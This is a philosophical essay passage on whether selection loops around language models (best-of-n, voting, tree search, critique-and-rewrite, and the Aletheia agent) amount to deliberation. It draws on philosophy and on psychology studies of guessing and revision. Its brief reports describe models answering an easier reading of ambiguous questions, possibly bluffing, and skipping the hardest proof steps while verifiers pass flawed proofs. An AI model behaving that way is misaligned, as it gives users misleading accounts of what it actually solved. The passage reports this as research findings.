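The tennis reply also makes it harder to exclude machines on the basis of how they work. If a general "if … then" state can control behaviour with no inference in between, so can a line of code that keeps a chain if its score is above 0.5. Boghossian excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At best, he says, we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. A critic could accept this point about whose reasoning it is and still grant that the machine has the right structure.

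Another opponent, Mark Richard, describes something close to best-of-n. He thinks that most adult inference happens out of sight. A conclusion turns up, and the person is responsible for it because they can still endorse or reject it. He compares the person to a vice-president of quality control, who did not make the widgets but has to answer for any defective ones she lets through. Boghossian objects that this makes the person responsible for the result and not for the reasoning. He adds that to decide whether to keep the conclusion, the person has to ask whether it really follows, which is explicit reasoning. Whether best-of-n counts as deliberation would then depend on what the scorer does when it inspects a chain.

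### A generator and a selector

In all the loops described so far, chance helps to write the candidates. Can a process that gets its ideas partly at random be thinking at all? The poet Paul Valéry held that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them, and he gave most of the credit for genius to the chooser. Dennett (1978), in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, quotes him and builds a model of human decisions on the same idea:

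1. When a person faces an important decision, something in them generates considerations that bear on it. Which ones come up is partly undetermined.
2. The person rejects some of these as irrelevant, consciously or unconsciously.
3. The person reasons from the considerations that remain and reaches a decision.

In Dennett's example, Jones has job offers from the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. Considerations A to F occur to her, and she accepts Swarthmore's offer. Afterwards, consideration G occurs to her, and she realises that it would have led her to choose Chicago. If chance determined whether G occurred to her in time, nobody could have predicted her choice, even with full knowledge of her beliefs and preferences. Either choice would still have made sense given the considerations that had occurred to her.

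It matters where chance enters deliberation. It might determine which of several hundred identical cans of soup a shopper picks, but nothing of interest depends on that. Dennett says it would be insane to hope for chance to come in at the very end, after reasoning has found the best option. Chance can be useful earlier, before considerations are assessed. People don't have time to review everything they know, so it may be efficient to generate some considerations partly at random and test those.

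Sampling from a network puts most of the chance in this useful position, early in the chain, where random choices of token affect whether the chain mentions the bakery's café. Bahuguna's measurements showed that little is left to chance by the end. Chain D, which omits the café, resembles Jones's reasoning before her afterthought. AlphaZero-style search is different because chance enters after the assessment, when the search picks the next step at random, with odds that depend on how often it visited each option.

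A computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic procedure, so the computer could in principle draw the same ten chains again. This makes no difference to Dennett's model. He says the generator has to be patternless, but it would work just as well if a person's breakfast determined which thoughts occurred to them. He admits that this is a little embarrassing, since he had included undetermined chance for the sake of libertarians, the philosophers who think free choices cannot be determined by earlier causes.

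Plain best-of-n differs from Dennett's model at the third step. Jones reasons from all the considerations she has kept, whereas the loop generates complete arguments and returns one of them. If two chains each contain a useful point that the other lacks, the loop loses one of those points. A loop that collected the useful points from several chains and had the network reason from them in a new prompt would be much closer to Dennett's model.

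### Blind variation

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge needs a way of producing variants, a consistent criterion for selecting among them and a way of preserving those selected. He called variation "blind" when correct trials are no more likely to come up than incorrect ones and a later trial does not use the direction of an earlier error to correct it. The variants need not all be equally likely. In creative thought, the trials take place on a mental substitute for the world, so a bad idea does little harm.

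In 1977, Karl Popper similarly compared new ideas to genetic mutations, which arise by chance before natural selection weeds them out. The passage appears on Information Philosopher, a website that collects writings on free will.

Best-of-n is blind in Campbell's sense only in that no chain corrects an earlier one. But the chains are much better than blind guesses, since four in ten reach 18. Campbell allowed for such an advantage but held that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection must have produced it. That explanation fits neural networks badly, because training repeatedly adjusts their weights in the direction that reduces the error, and his definition of blindness excludes such guidance.

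Dennett had earlier defended generate-and-test on different grounds in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975). He argued that psychology cannot explain intelligence by positing an equally intelligent part inside the head. Natural selection explains the appearance of design without a designer. Similarly, a process that generates options internally and tests them might produce intelligent behaviour from parts that are less intelligent than the whole.

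### Chance and the clever selector

Robert Kane, himself a libertarian about free will, objects that the agent doesn't control the chance part of two-stage models like Dennett's. He argues that what chance supplies, together with other factors, then fully determines the agent's response, so at the moment of choice the agent controls nothing that determines the outcome. Information Philosopher quotes this objection from correspondence with Kane and also gives Alfred Mele's reply that an agent may still control how to respond to a consideration that comes to mind by chance.

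Mele's reply is good enough for the question of whether the process is thinking. Kane's objection concerns ultimate responsibility, and it would apply equally to a mind with no chance in it if earlier causes fixed all its choices. Dennett also points out that a generator can be partly random and still reflect its owner's history. A moral education makes some considerations more likely to occur to a person without determining which ones do. Training has a comparable effect on a network, whose weights made 18 the most likely answer even though chance picks one chain out of ten.

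Another worry is that explaining intelligence by selection only moves the intelligence into the selector, which seems to need the same understanding to recognise a good idea. Campbell answered that the selector's knowledge is itself the product of earlier selection. Dennett answered that we can keep dividing the selector into simpler parts until each does something that needs no intelligence.

How much knowledge the selector needs depends heavily on the task. In the Game of 24, there are only 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps. A short program could try them all, check each result against 24, and find a solution whenever there is one, without any cleverness in the generator or the selector. But when a model grades essays or informal proofs, the grading may take as much understanding as the writing. The objection is then right that selection hasn't explained the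 intelligence, but this shows only that much of the thinking happens in the selector, not that the whole process isn't thinking.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments with mixed models, the search did much better when the stronger model proposed steps than when it scored them. So Valéry's view that the chooser deserves most of the credit doesn't hold generally either.

### Four conditions

These accounts don't combine into a single definition, but they suggest four conditions that we can apply to a loop:

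1. The process aims to settle a question.
2. Candidates survive because of how good their reasons are.
3. Something compares the candidates by their content.
4. The standard and the control are the agent's own.

The requirement of an aim follows from the definition of deliberation as making up one's mind. Boghossian also requires an aim, since he thinks a reasoner is trying to work out what they have reason to believe, and Dennett's model begins with a person who has a decision to make. Campbell's scheme doesn't require one, because it also covers evolution, which has no aim. For a program, having an aim could mean only that it works towards an answer and stops when it has one. It could also mean that the program itself has a purpose, and accounts that call deliberation voluntary require something like this stronger sense. I'll use the weaker sense for the loops, because the stronger one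 raises the question of ownership in the fourth condition.

The meditator, the man bolting from the alarm and the depressive all show why survival has to depend on reasons. This condition is stronger in some accounts than in others. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* requires the deliberator to treat considerations as reasons, and Boghossian requires the thinker to take them as support. Silverstein requires only a response to their justifying force. Kornblith's condition, sensitivity to content, is too weak to guarantee even that response, and Campbell requires only a consistent criterion, whatever it favours.

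The comparison condition comes from the idea of weighing, which is central to the ordinary definition and to Baron's and Dennett's models. Boghossian's inferences don't need comparison, since "the streets are wet" has no rival in the example, and Campbell's selector can test its variants one by one. The condition excludes the program that tries all 3,888 combinations, which few people would say deliberates, even though it aims at an answer and keeps a candidate only if the arithmetic works.

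Boghossian and Silverstein both require that deliberation be the agent's own. Boghossian bases this requirement on responsibility, and Silverstein bases it on the difference between what a person does and what happens inside them. Baron prefers the view that we direct our own deliberations to a "program view", on which they execute a program "foisted on the subject". He presents his preferred view as the way we should look at ourselves, not as a further fact about the world. Campbell and Kornblith do not require ownership. Whether outside code could meet such a requirement is a separate question from how that code selects among reasoning paths.

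The list leaves out consciousness because the accounts disagree about it, and the other conditions don't settle the disagreement. The ordinary definition requires it. Boghossian expects the thinker to be aware of the premises and the conclusion, but allows the aim and the taking to be tacit. Dennett allows a person to reject considerations unconsciously, while Campbell's scheme applies to processes with no mind. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that deliberation depends on responses that are not themselves deliberation, so those responses need not be conscious even if deliberation is. A reader who thinks deliberation must be conscious can treat the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

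### The loops against the first three

| Loop | Does it aim to settle a question? | Do candidates survive because of their reasons? | Does anything compare them by content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a test | Yes, in the weak sense | Yes with a proof checker; no if the test checks only the answer | No, each faces the test alone |
| Best-of-n with a judge | Yes, in the weak sense | As far as the judge's marks follow the quality of the argument | Only if the judge reads candidates together |
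| Voting | Yes, in the weak sense | No, the count uses only the answers | No, it only matches final answers |
| Tree search | Yes, in the weak sense | Partly, since scores may reflect prospects as well as reasons | Usually not, except where candidates share a prompt |

We can test the answers in the second column by experiment. In chain A from the bakery problem, we can introduce errors that cancel out: 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 18. A vote would count this chain exactly as before, and a test that checks only for 18 would pass it. A proof checker would reject the same argument if it were written formally. A judge that responds to reasons should give the chain a much lower mark than the original. If we instead keep the working sound and make the prose clumsy, the judge's mark should barely change.

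A judge might fail either half of the experiment. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality, which would put it nearer to the depressive than to the man who works out that the streets are wet. Its score depends on what the chain contains, but not necessarily on whether the steps support the answer. Trained scorers therefore meet the condition to varying degrees, and high accuracy doesn't show that a scorer meets it, because the shortest-chain rule also picks well without any assessment of reasons.

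Tree search complicates the question because a value model can give a sound step a low score when the network tends to go wrong after it, as the bakery example showed. The loop might then prune a good reason. People do something similar when they avoid a sound method that they know they usually bungle. This can be sensible, but it is a judgement about the reasoner rather than the reason. The search formula's bonus for rarely visited branches is easier to count as deliberation, because it affects which branch gets attention next, and Dennett counts decisions about what to look into further as part of deliberating.

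The third condition is the hardest for these loops to meet, because picking the highest score compares only the scores. Yao and colleagues' vote on five plans is an exception, since GPT-4 analysed all five together. Zhao and colleagues' system also compares solutions in pairs, but only to settle near-ties. The correct answer, 601, scored too far ahead for that, so the system didn't compare it with any other solution. The same loop would therefore meet the condition only when the top scores are close.

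Requiring a comparison between candidates looks too strict. Someone who takes the first acceptable flat they visit, after weighing its rent against its location, has deliberated even if they never compared it with another flat. If weighing the considerations for and against a single candidate is enough, a judge that did this for the solution ending in 601 could also meet the condition. We can't tell from the high score alone whether it did.

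## How does this selection compare with human drafting and revision?

A person looking for a flat usually learns something from each one they turn down. After two noisy flats, they may start by asking about the street. In plain best-of-n, the model generates the hundredth chain without using anything from the earlier ones. Psychologists have studied several human activities that resemble the loops in some way, including guessing twice at the same question, thinking of options, planning moves in a game and revising an essay. These activities differ mainly in how much of a failed attempt carries over into the next.

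### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) tested whether averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy. Participants guessed the answers to eight general-knowledge questions. Some then unexpectedly had to make a second, different guess at each question straight away, while others got the same questions again three weeks later. Overall, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger after three weeks. Vul and Pashler estimated that asking oneself again at once is worth about a tenth as much as asking a second person, and that asking oneself again after three weeks is worth about a third as much. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a preregistered replication, found the benefit at both delays.

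Some algebra shows why forgetting should help. Treat a guess as the truth plus a constant bias b plus a random error with variance σ². If the random errors in two guesses have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

compared with b² + σ² for one guess. At ρ = 0.8, averaging removes a tenth of the random part, and at ρ = 0.4 it removes three tenths. A person who still remembers the first guess will probably stay close to it, which keeps ρ high. Waiting lowers ρ, but no amount of waiting or averaging reduces b.

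Separate runs of a network on one prompt have ρ = 0 from the start, while a person's guesses become only partly independent, and only after weeks. The bias remains, as it does for people. Vul and Pashler also took their result as evidence that a person's guess is a sample from a range of possible answers in the mind. This is a theory about people, but it describes how a network's sampling code works.

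Other researchers have tried to get a more independent second guess without the wait. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then use those reasons to make a new one. Averaging the two improved accuracy more than averaging two ordinary guesses. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, participants made the second estimate from another person's point of view. The average was more accurate than the first estimate for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. It was still no better than the average of two different people's estimates, presumably because one person's two estimates share a bias that two people's estimates may not.

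The method also seems to work for non-numerical judgements. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, 113 people decided in three separate blocks whether pairs of photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. Averaging each person's repeated answers improved performance.

In all these experiments, the participants supplied the guesses and the researchers averaged them, much as a language model supplies reasoning chains for outside code to count. A person could also do the averaging, but the improvement in accuracy doesn't require them to reconsider anything.

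### The first options that come to mind

Most experiments on decisions give people a list of alternatives, so they don't examine where the alternatives come from. To study this, Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, had athletes watch filmed scenes from a handball match, name the actions open to them and then choose one. Early options tended to be better than later ones, and ways of thinking that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent choices. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, tested 73 children aged 6 to 13 four times on a soccer task. The children also came up with better options first, and they came up with only a few.

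In best-of-n, the first chain is no better on average than the hundredth, so extra chains do harm only when the scorer is faulty. People can also choose worse when they have more candidates. An athlete who keeps thinking of options, for example, adds weaker ones and may pick one of them.

The athletes' results probably depend on experience and having little time. Someone with months to choose a city to live in has less reason to trust their first idea.

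A review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) suggests a more general explanation for the small number of options. Drawing on several areas of cognitive science, they concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Much of the selection therefore happens before a person is aware of any options. Similarly, training makes some of a network's lines of reasoning far more likely than others before the outer loop chooses anything.

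Planning in games is the human activity closest to tree search. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted the players' moves with a search program that looks further into promising positions and drops branches that look poor. They tested the program by using it to predict moves, response times and eye movements. The best-fitting search depth was greater for more skilled players, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app.

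The depth is an estimate from a model, since nobody can watch a player's search directly. But the study gives good reason to think that people do something like pruning a tree, and that searching further is part of skill. A person may also carry more from one branch to another than the usual loop does. A player who finds that a line loses to a certain reply can look out for the same reply in the next line.

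### What writers do with a first draft

In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes published a model of writing based on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. Its three main processes are planning, in which the writer comes up with ideas, organises them and sets goals; translating, in which the writer puts the plan into words; and reviewing, in which the writer evaluates and changes the text. A "monitor" determines when the writer switches between them. Any process can interrupt another, so a writer halfway through a sentence may go back and change the plan. The goals can also change, because people find out what they think partly by writing it down.

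We shouldn't infer much from the monitor's close resemblance, on a diagram, to an outer loop that calls a generator and a scorer. Hayes, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, later removed the monitor from the model, along with planning and reviewing as separate processes. Thinking aloud also reveals only what writers are conscious of, and Flower and Hayes learned little from it about how writers form sentences.

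In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, Sommers (1980) compared how 20 first-year university students and 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics, revised their work. Each wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted the changes into deletions, substitutions, additions and reorderings, and recorded whether each affected a word, phrase, sentence or theme. She also interviewed every writer three times.

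The students mostly replaced words. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas, and they stopped once they thought the text broke no rules. Several sensed that "something larger" was wrong but had no method for finding it. The experienced writers said they revised mainly to find the shape of the argument. Their first drafts were scattered attempts to work out what they wanted to cover, and they would restructure them or cut whole pages. One, who was much fonder of a passage just after writing it than a day or two later, recommended waiting.

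Forty writers from two cities are a small sample, and the groups differed in age and occupation as well as in writing experience. A later dissertation, *Revision Strategies of Basic and Competent Writers*, found that competent writers revised in long episodes in which one change led to another, while basic writers made isolated changes. The basic writers had the same strategies available, but they seemed to use them less because producing text at all took so much of their effort, and because they thought of writing as a two-draft process.

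### Where the loops part from the writers

| | Does a rejected attempt inform the next? | What happens to it? | Does the critic share the writer's memory and aims? | How many attempts? | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second guess after weeks | Very little | Averaged with the new one | No critic | Two or three | No |
| Best-of-n | No | Thrown away | Not the memory; the aims depend on the scorer | Up to thousands | No |
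| Voting | No | Counted, then thrown away | No critic | Often dozens or hundreds | No |
| Tree search | Only through scores | Cut back to an earlier step | Usually has only the partial chain | Many short branches | No |
| Experienced writer | Yes | Edited, sometimes heavily cut | Yes, though waiting weakens the memory | A few drafts | Yes |
| Critique and rewrite | Yes, through the draft and the criticism | Edited, or replaced | Often the same weights, with only the text supplied | A few, up to a set limit | Not by design |

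People write fewer drafts than a model does partly because each one takes them longer. A person who wrote an essay 200 times from scratch would spend years on it and could not forget the earlier versions. People therefore rely on good early ideas and on repairing what they have, while a loop with a reliable test can generate many attempts and discard most of them.

A search loop can't easily change its goal partway through, because it compares candidates by scoring them all against the same question. If the question changed, the old scores would no longer be comparable with the new ones. This doesn't matter for a bakery sum. But an essayist who discovers in the second draft that the first was about the wrong thing has made progress, and a scorer with the original instructions would probably give the second draft a lower score for straying from the topic.

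### Loops that criticise and rewrite

In the loops closest to revision, the code passes a draft and a written criticism back to the network:

1. The network writes a draft.
2. A critic, often the same network with a different prompt, gets the question and the draft and lists what is wrong.
3. The network gets the question, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version.
4. The loop repeats this until the critic approves or the attempts run out.

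Chain D leaves out the café's loaves. Rejection sampling would draw another chain, with the same 0.4 chance of reaching 18 as before. In a revision loop, the critic might write "the four loaves for the café are missing", and with that line in the prompt, the network is much more likely to subtract them.

But criticism can also damage a correct draft. Let p be the probability that a draft is right. The critic objects to a wrong draft with probability c, and the rewrite then corrects it with probability r. The critic objects to a right draft with probability f, and the rewrite then spoils it with probability s. After one round, the probability of a right answer is

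p + (1 − p)cr − pfs

Suppose c, r and s are all 0.5 and f is 0.2. A network that starts at 0.40 improves to 0.51, while one that starts at 0.90 falls to about 0.84. The break-even point is about 0.71. The same critic can therefore help a weak network and harm a strong one, because most of the strong network's drafts are already good and revision can spoil them. Keeping the original draft unless the critic is confident reduces f and therefore the harm.

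A critic that has seen the writer's reasoning may also be too easily persuaded by it. *QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that the prover and verifier fell into circular reasoning when they shared a context, so the system now gives them separate contexts. The models also had a habit similar to the student writers': they kept working on the easy steps of a proof and skipped the hardest part. The prover must now mark the key original step, and the verifier enforces this.

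When one current model both generated and verified proofs, it accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts in each subject agreed with all 17. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about one time in twenty. The figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report the same need for separation at Google DeepMind. Their model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing once they separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it and gave the model suitable instructions. They suggest that training may have rewarded guessing or bluffing, or that a long stretch of reasoning may make a wrong solution look more probable than it should.

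If their second explanation is right, removing the reasoning helps a loop in the same way that waiting a day or two helped the writer in Sommers's study, but it is quicker and removes the earlier thinking more completely. A critic with no record of the reasons for a step may object to it even when it is good, but for finding errors the benefit seems to outweigh this drawback.

Loops of this kind can greatly improve the results of ordinary models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Huang and Yang's pipeline, which checks and refines solutions. Using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the models solve without it. But it also runs the model many more times, so we can't tell from a comparison with single attempts how much of the gain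 comes from the criticism.

### Aletheia

Aletheia, the Google agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, is a better test because the researchers compared it with Deep Think at similar computing power. They had first increased Deep Think's computing power by orders of magnitude, and its accuracy on Olympiad problems rose, then levelled off. Accuracy on doctoral-level exercises followed the same pattern but was much lower, and expert mathematicians found the model too prone to mistakes for longer research arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing power alone would not be enough, and built a loop of generating, verifying and revising around Deep Think.

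Aletheia scored 93% on a set of 30 Olympiad-style problems, higher than Deep Think scored with the same underlying model at any amount of computing power tested. Aletheia used no tools on these problems, so web search can't explain the difference. On the doctoral exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and over 82% of those solutions were right.

The verifier did much worse on open problems. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved. The agent returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and human experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

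| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only on an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The model was older and weaker than the one used for the other results, but the difficulty of the problems would have lowered the figures anyway. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the drafts are right, 83% of those it passes are right. If only one draft in twenty is right, only 20% of those the same verifier passes are right. On hard problems, even a fairly good verifier passes mostly wrong drafts, because most of the drafts it checks are wrong.

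The 50 answers to the wrong question point to a different fault. According to Feng and colleagues, the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, even if no expert would read it that way. The verifier let these answers through. It also uses a Gemini model, so it probably tends to interpret questions the same way, and it may have checked the proofs quite accurately against the wrong question. An experienced writer may also end up answering a different question from the one they began with, but normally because they have found a better one, whereas Aletheia moved to an easier question without detecting the change.

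Nine of the 13 good answers matched solutions already in the mathematical literature. The other four were new as far as the researchers could tell, but their experts thought none was enough for a research paper by itself. Separately, the agent produced all the mathematical content of one paper without human help. Feng and colleagues stress that such successes are rare.

The researchers later gave Deep Think the same 13 problems, with about twice the computing power per problem, and it solved eight. This comparison may make the loop look better than it is, because they chose problems that Aletheia had already solved, so Deep Think could match Aletheia but not beat it. A second run of Aletheia might also have missed some of the 13.

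*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter trial. FirstProof is a set of ten research questions whose authors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. The team ran two versions of the Aletheia agent, A and B, with different underlying models. Both answered the same six questions and gave up on the other four. By majority expert opinion, four of A's answers and five of B's were right, including at least one for each of the six questions. Experts disagreed about one of the six, which five of seven accepted. The team organised the assessment itself, and some of the experts had ties to Google.

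One of the failures followed a revision. After each run, a further prompt had Deep Think act as a journal's reviewer. It had to analyse the problem independently, check the solution line by line and label it correct, wrong or fixable, where "fixable" meant a sound approach with minor errors or missing steps. The reviewer labelled two of A's solutions fixable, and the system revised both. Experts accepted one but judged the other critically flawed, because both of its arguments used a rule about a quantity called the Euler characteristic without establishing the conditions that the rule needs. The reviewer had treated a failed proof as one that needed tidying, which is the mistake Sommers saw in her students.

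The number of attempts depended on the problem. On the seventh question, which had appeared in a book as an open problem, the agent used ten times more computing power than on any previous problem. The generator took longer to produce each candidate, and the candidates needed more rounds to pass the verifier. People also spend longer on harder problems, whereas a best-of-n loop with a fixed n samples the same number of chains for every question.

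The headline figure of six out of ten also depends on human selection. Neither version had six right answers, so the researchers used their own mathematical expertise to pick the better of two finished solutions to each question. They accurately describe the generation of the solutions as free of any human intervention, but that description doesn't cover this best-of-two selection.

### Reading several attempts and writing a new one

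A loop can also put several finished attempts into one prompt and have the network write a new answer. Suppose one chain for the bakery problem forgets the café's loaves and gets 26, and another forgets the staff's and gets 24. Both answers are wrong, but the chains together include both subtractions, so a network given both chains has the information it needs to reach the correct answer, 18.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes Deep Think as working in roughly this way, but Google hasn't published a test that separates the effect of combining attempts from the effect of having more of them. Combining attempts also carries a plausible risk, because if one stretch of faulty reasoning can make a wrong solution look better supported, five attempts with the same fault in one prompt might do so even more.

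In the FirstProof trial, two of the researchers, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, solved the tenth question by sampling outputs from the public version of Deep Think and combining the best parts themselves. Their solution was as efficient as the one version A had found, and Feng and colleagues say finding it took much less computing power. This is only one problem, and the two had the expertise to know what to keep. Still, the network had evidently produced useful parts that no single output combined as well.

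In some newer systems, agents share partial results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one called Danus, in which a group of agents builds a common graph of verified facts, so other agents can still use what was verified during a failed attempt. The notes compare Danus to a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert, and a plain loop of generator and verifier to "one mathematician and a referee".

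Revision loops are more like review by a referee than like a writer rereading their own draft, because a referee works from the text alone and reports faults to someone else, who makes the changes. The loop is still closer to human drafting than any of the sampling methods are, because the earlier text and the objections to it shape what comes next. Independent sampling, with or without a vote, is more like asking oneself the same question again after forgetting the first answer. When a network is given several of its own attempts as input, the nearest human case may be someone who finds a folder of their old drafts, has no memory of writing them, and uses them to write the finished piece.

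## Is the choice the agent's own when outside code makes it?

Suppose a user runs the bakery problem through a best-of-n loop on Monday. The loop draws eight chains, a perfect scorer marks them, and the user gets 18. Overnight, a developer replaces that scorer with the one that gives shorter working higher marks. On Tuesday the user asks again and gets 26. Each scorer returns its answer in more than nine batches out of ten, so neither result is a fluke. Did the agent change its mind, or did someone else make the choice?

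The fourth condition for deliberation, that the standard and the control be the agent's own, depends on how we answer.

### Swapping the scorer

The network is the same and gives each chain the same probability on both days, so if the agent is the network, it hasn't changed its mind. Two products could also use the same network at the same time, each with a different one of the two scorers, and if the network were making the choice, it would be choosing both 18 and 26.

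If the agent is the network together with the loop, part of it did change when the scorer was replaced overnight, but we wouldn't normally call that changing one's mind. A woman who chose a flat for its low rent may move to a more expensive one after a winter of late trains. The delays gave her a reason to care more about her journey to work, and she could explain it. Nothing in the loop's earlier work, by contrast, led to the new scorer. The closest human case would be someone who wakes up with different preferences because a surgeon implanted them.

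The developer didn't exactly choose 26 either, and may never have seen the question or any of the chains. The developer is in much the same position as an examination board that starts to reward brevity, which can change who wins a prize without picking the winner.

We can also run the test the other way, by keeping the brevity scorer and replacing the network with one that never forgets the café. The loop will then nearly always return 18 again. So swapping the scorer shows that the network alone doesn't determine the answer, but not that the scorer alone does. The test is more useful for finding the standard for choosing among the chains. If a developer can reverse the result by editing a few lines of code, without changing the network or its chains, then those lines contain the standard.

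A standard can be outside a thinker's head and still be the thinker's own, as when a pilot works through a checklist. So the location of the scorer doesn't settle whose choice it is, and we need an account of when an outside resource belongs to the agent that uses it.

### The agency problem

In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people, Otto and Inga, who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto looks up the address in a notebook, which he relies on for facts that most people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook can count as part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

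Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could be extended in the same way. They built a system called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy:

1. A user types a question into an app.
2. The app searches a database of 58 of Clark's publications for the passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. The app puts those passages and the question into a prompt and sends it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.
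4. GPT-3.5 writes an answer, and the app shows it to the user.

Smart and colleagues found two difficulties with comparing the database to Otto's notebook. The smaller one is that the database may be redundant. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned about Clark's work in training, and when they told it to impersonate him, it answered some questions almost as well without the database. They don't think this matters much, because Inga could use a notebook too, and when she consulted it, it would serve the same function as Otto's. The same reasoning applies to selection. The network sometimes reaches 18 by itself, but the loop may still have contributed when it ran.

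Smart and colleagues call the other difficulty the "agency problem". Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to get to the museum, and what he reads guides what he does next. The app, not GPT-3.5, starts the database search and puts the passages into the model's prompt. The app also receives the question at the start and the answer at the end. Smart and colleagues therefore ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended thinking, when the model could just as well count as part of the app's. They think the flow of information favours the second reading.

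They also consider a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto. If George acts at Otto's request, or watches for signs that Otto needs a fact, then perhaps the mind being extended is still Otto's. But the app calls the model whenever a user types a question, so it doesn't serve the model as George serves Otto.

Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, though they concede the matter is not clear-cut. In a footnote, they add that the three of them disagree about how important the agency problem is, and that the paper gives the view of Smart, the lead author.

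They write about retrieval, and this report extends their argument to selection. In best-of-n, outside code again starts and ends the process, and the network never receives the result. The case for calling the choice the agent's own is therefore weaker than it is for Digital Andy, where the retrieved passages enter the model's prompt and affect what it writes. The case is stronger for tree search than for best-of-n, because the surviving partial chain goes back to the network.

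The outside code also differs from Otto's notebook in that it makes the choice. The notebook stores an address, and Otto decides to visit the museum. If the notebook also determined which museum he visited, we might accept it as part of his memory and still deny that the decision was his own.

Still, who starts the process can't matter most. Suppose a developer trains the network to open every reply with the word "search", and the code then draws eight chains and applies the brevity scorer as before. The network now triggers the loop, but the code still picks the same answer from the same batch by the same standard. One extra word could hardly turn someone else's selection into the network's own deliberation. Conversely, a student who checks a sum because her teacher told her to still does the checking herself.

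Whether the agent starts the process for a reason and uses the result matters more than whether outside code makes the choice. This fits active retrieval, a kind of system that Smart and colleagues think escapes the agency problem. The model can answer from what it learned in training or request a search. It requests one when the token probabilities in its first attempt suggest that its answer would be poor, then uses the results to write its answer.

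### The network as one part of a mind

In the agency problem, the network is the possible thinker, and the question is whether the surrounding code belongs to it. In his draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner instead starts from the whole system. He doubts that a language model alone is the kind of agent that could be rational or intelligent, because it has learned from the writing of many people with different views and lacks lasting memories of its own, stable desires and the ability to keep to a long plan. He proposes treating it as one component of a larger cognitive architecture, in which it would do some of the work that inner speech does in people.

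A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme keeps the steps in order and the child's attention on them while the child's hands tie the laces. Buckner thinks a language model could similarly coordinate other components, such as perception, memory and planning. One of his examples is Tree of Thoughts, the search system that Yao and colleagues tested on the Game of 24.

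If Buckner is right about where to look for the thinker, the agency problem is much less serious. We don't expect the part of a brain that produces speech to begin every deliberation, and a network that other components call on could likewise be a normal part of a thinking system. This is compatible with the view of Smart and colleagues, who also suggest that the model may be part of something larger. However, the larger system they have in mind is an app, and they don't suggest that the app is thinking.

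By Buckner's criteria, Tree of Thoughts doesn't get very far towards being an agent. The search code supplies some of the control that the network lacks, but it keeps nothing after the game ends, and a person sets the target of 24. Buckner treats setting one's own goals as a significant step towards agency, and his examples of it are other systems. One, by Colas and colleagues, works in a simulated kitchen. It combines things it has already done into new goals, such as cooking a vegetarian meal, and then plans how to achieve them.

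Another of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a Google robot system in which separate components describe the scene and report whether an action succeeded. Their reports go into the language model's prompt as text. When the prompt included a hint that a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. These outside components inform the model's next decision, whereas in Tree of Thoughts the outer loop mostly makes the decision and gives the model the resulting position.

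The Game of 24 results are good evidence that the parts of Tree of Thoughts work well together. That is not enough to make the parts one agent, since a person and a calculator also work well together.

### Does the system hold together?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that systems of this kind are agents in the normal sense. An agent, they argue, must be distinguishable from its surroundings, must remain the same agent during a session and from one session to the next, and must not keep contradicting itself. They think that agents made from language models struggle to meet these conditions because of four features of the underlying network:

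- It keeps no record of one call when it processes the next.
- It samples its output at random.
- Small changes of wording can change its answer a good deal.
- It receives everything about the world as text or other tokens.

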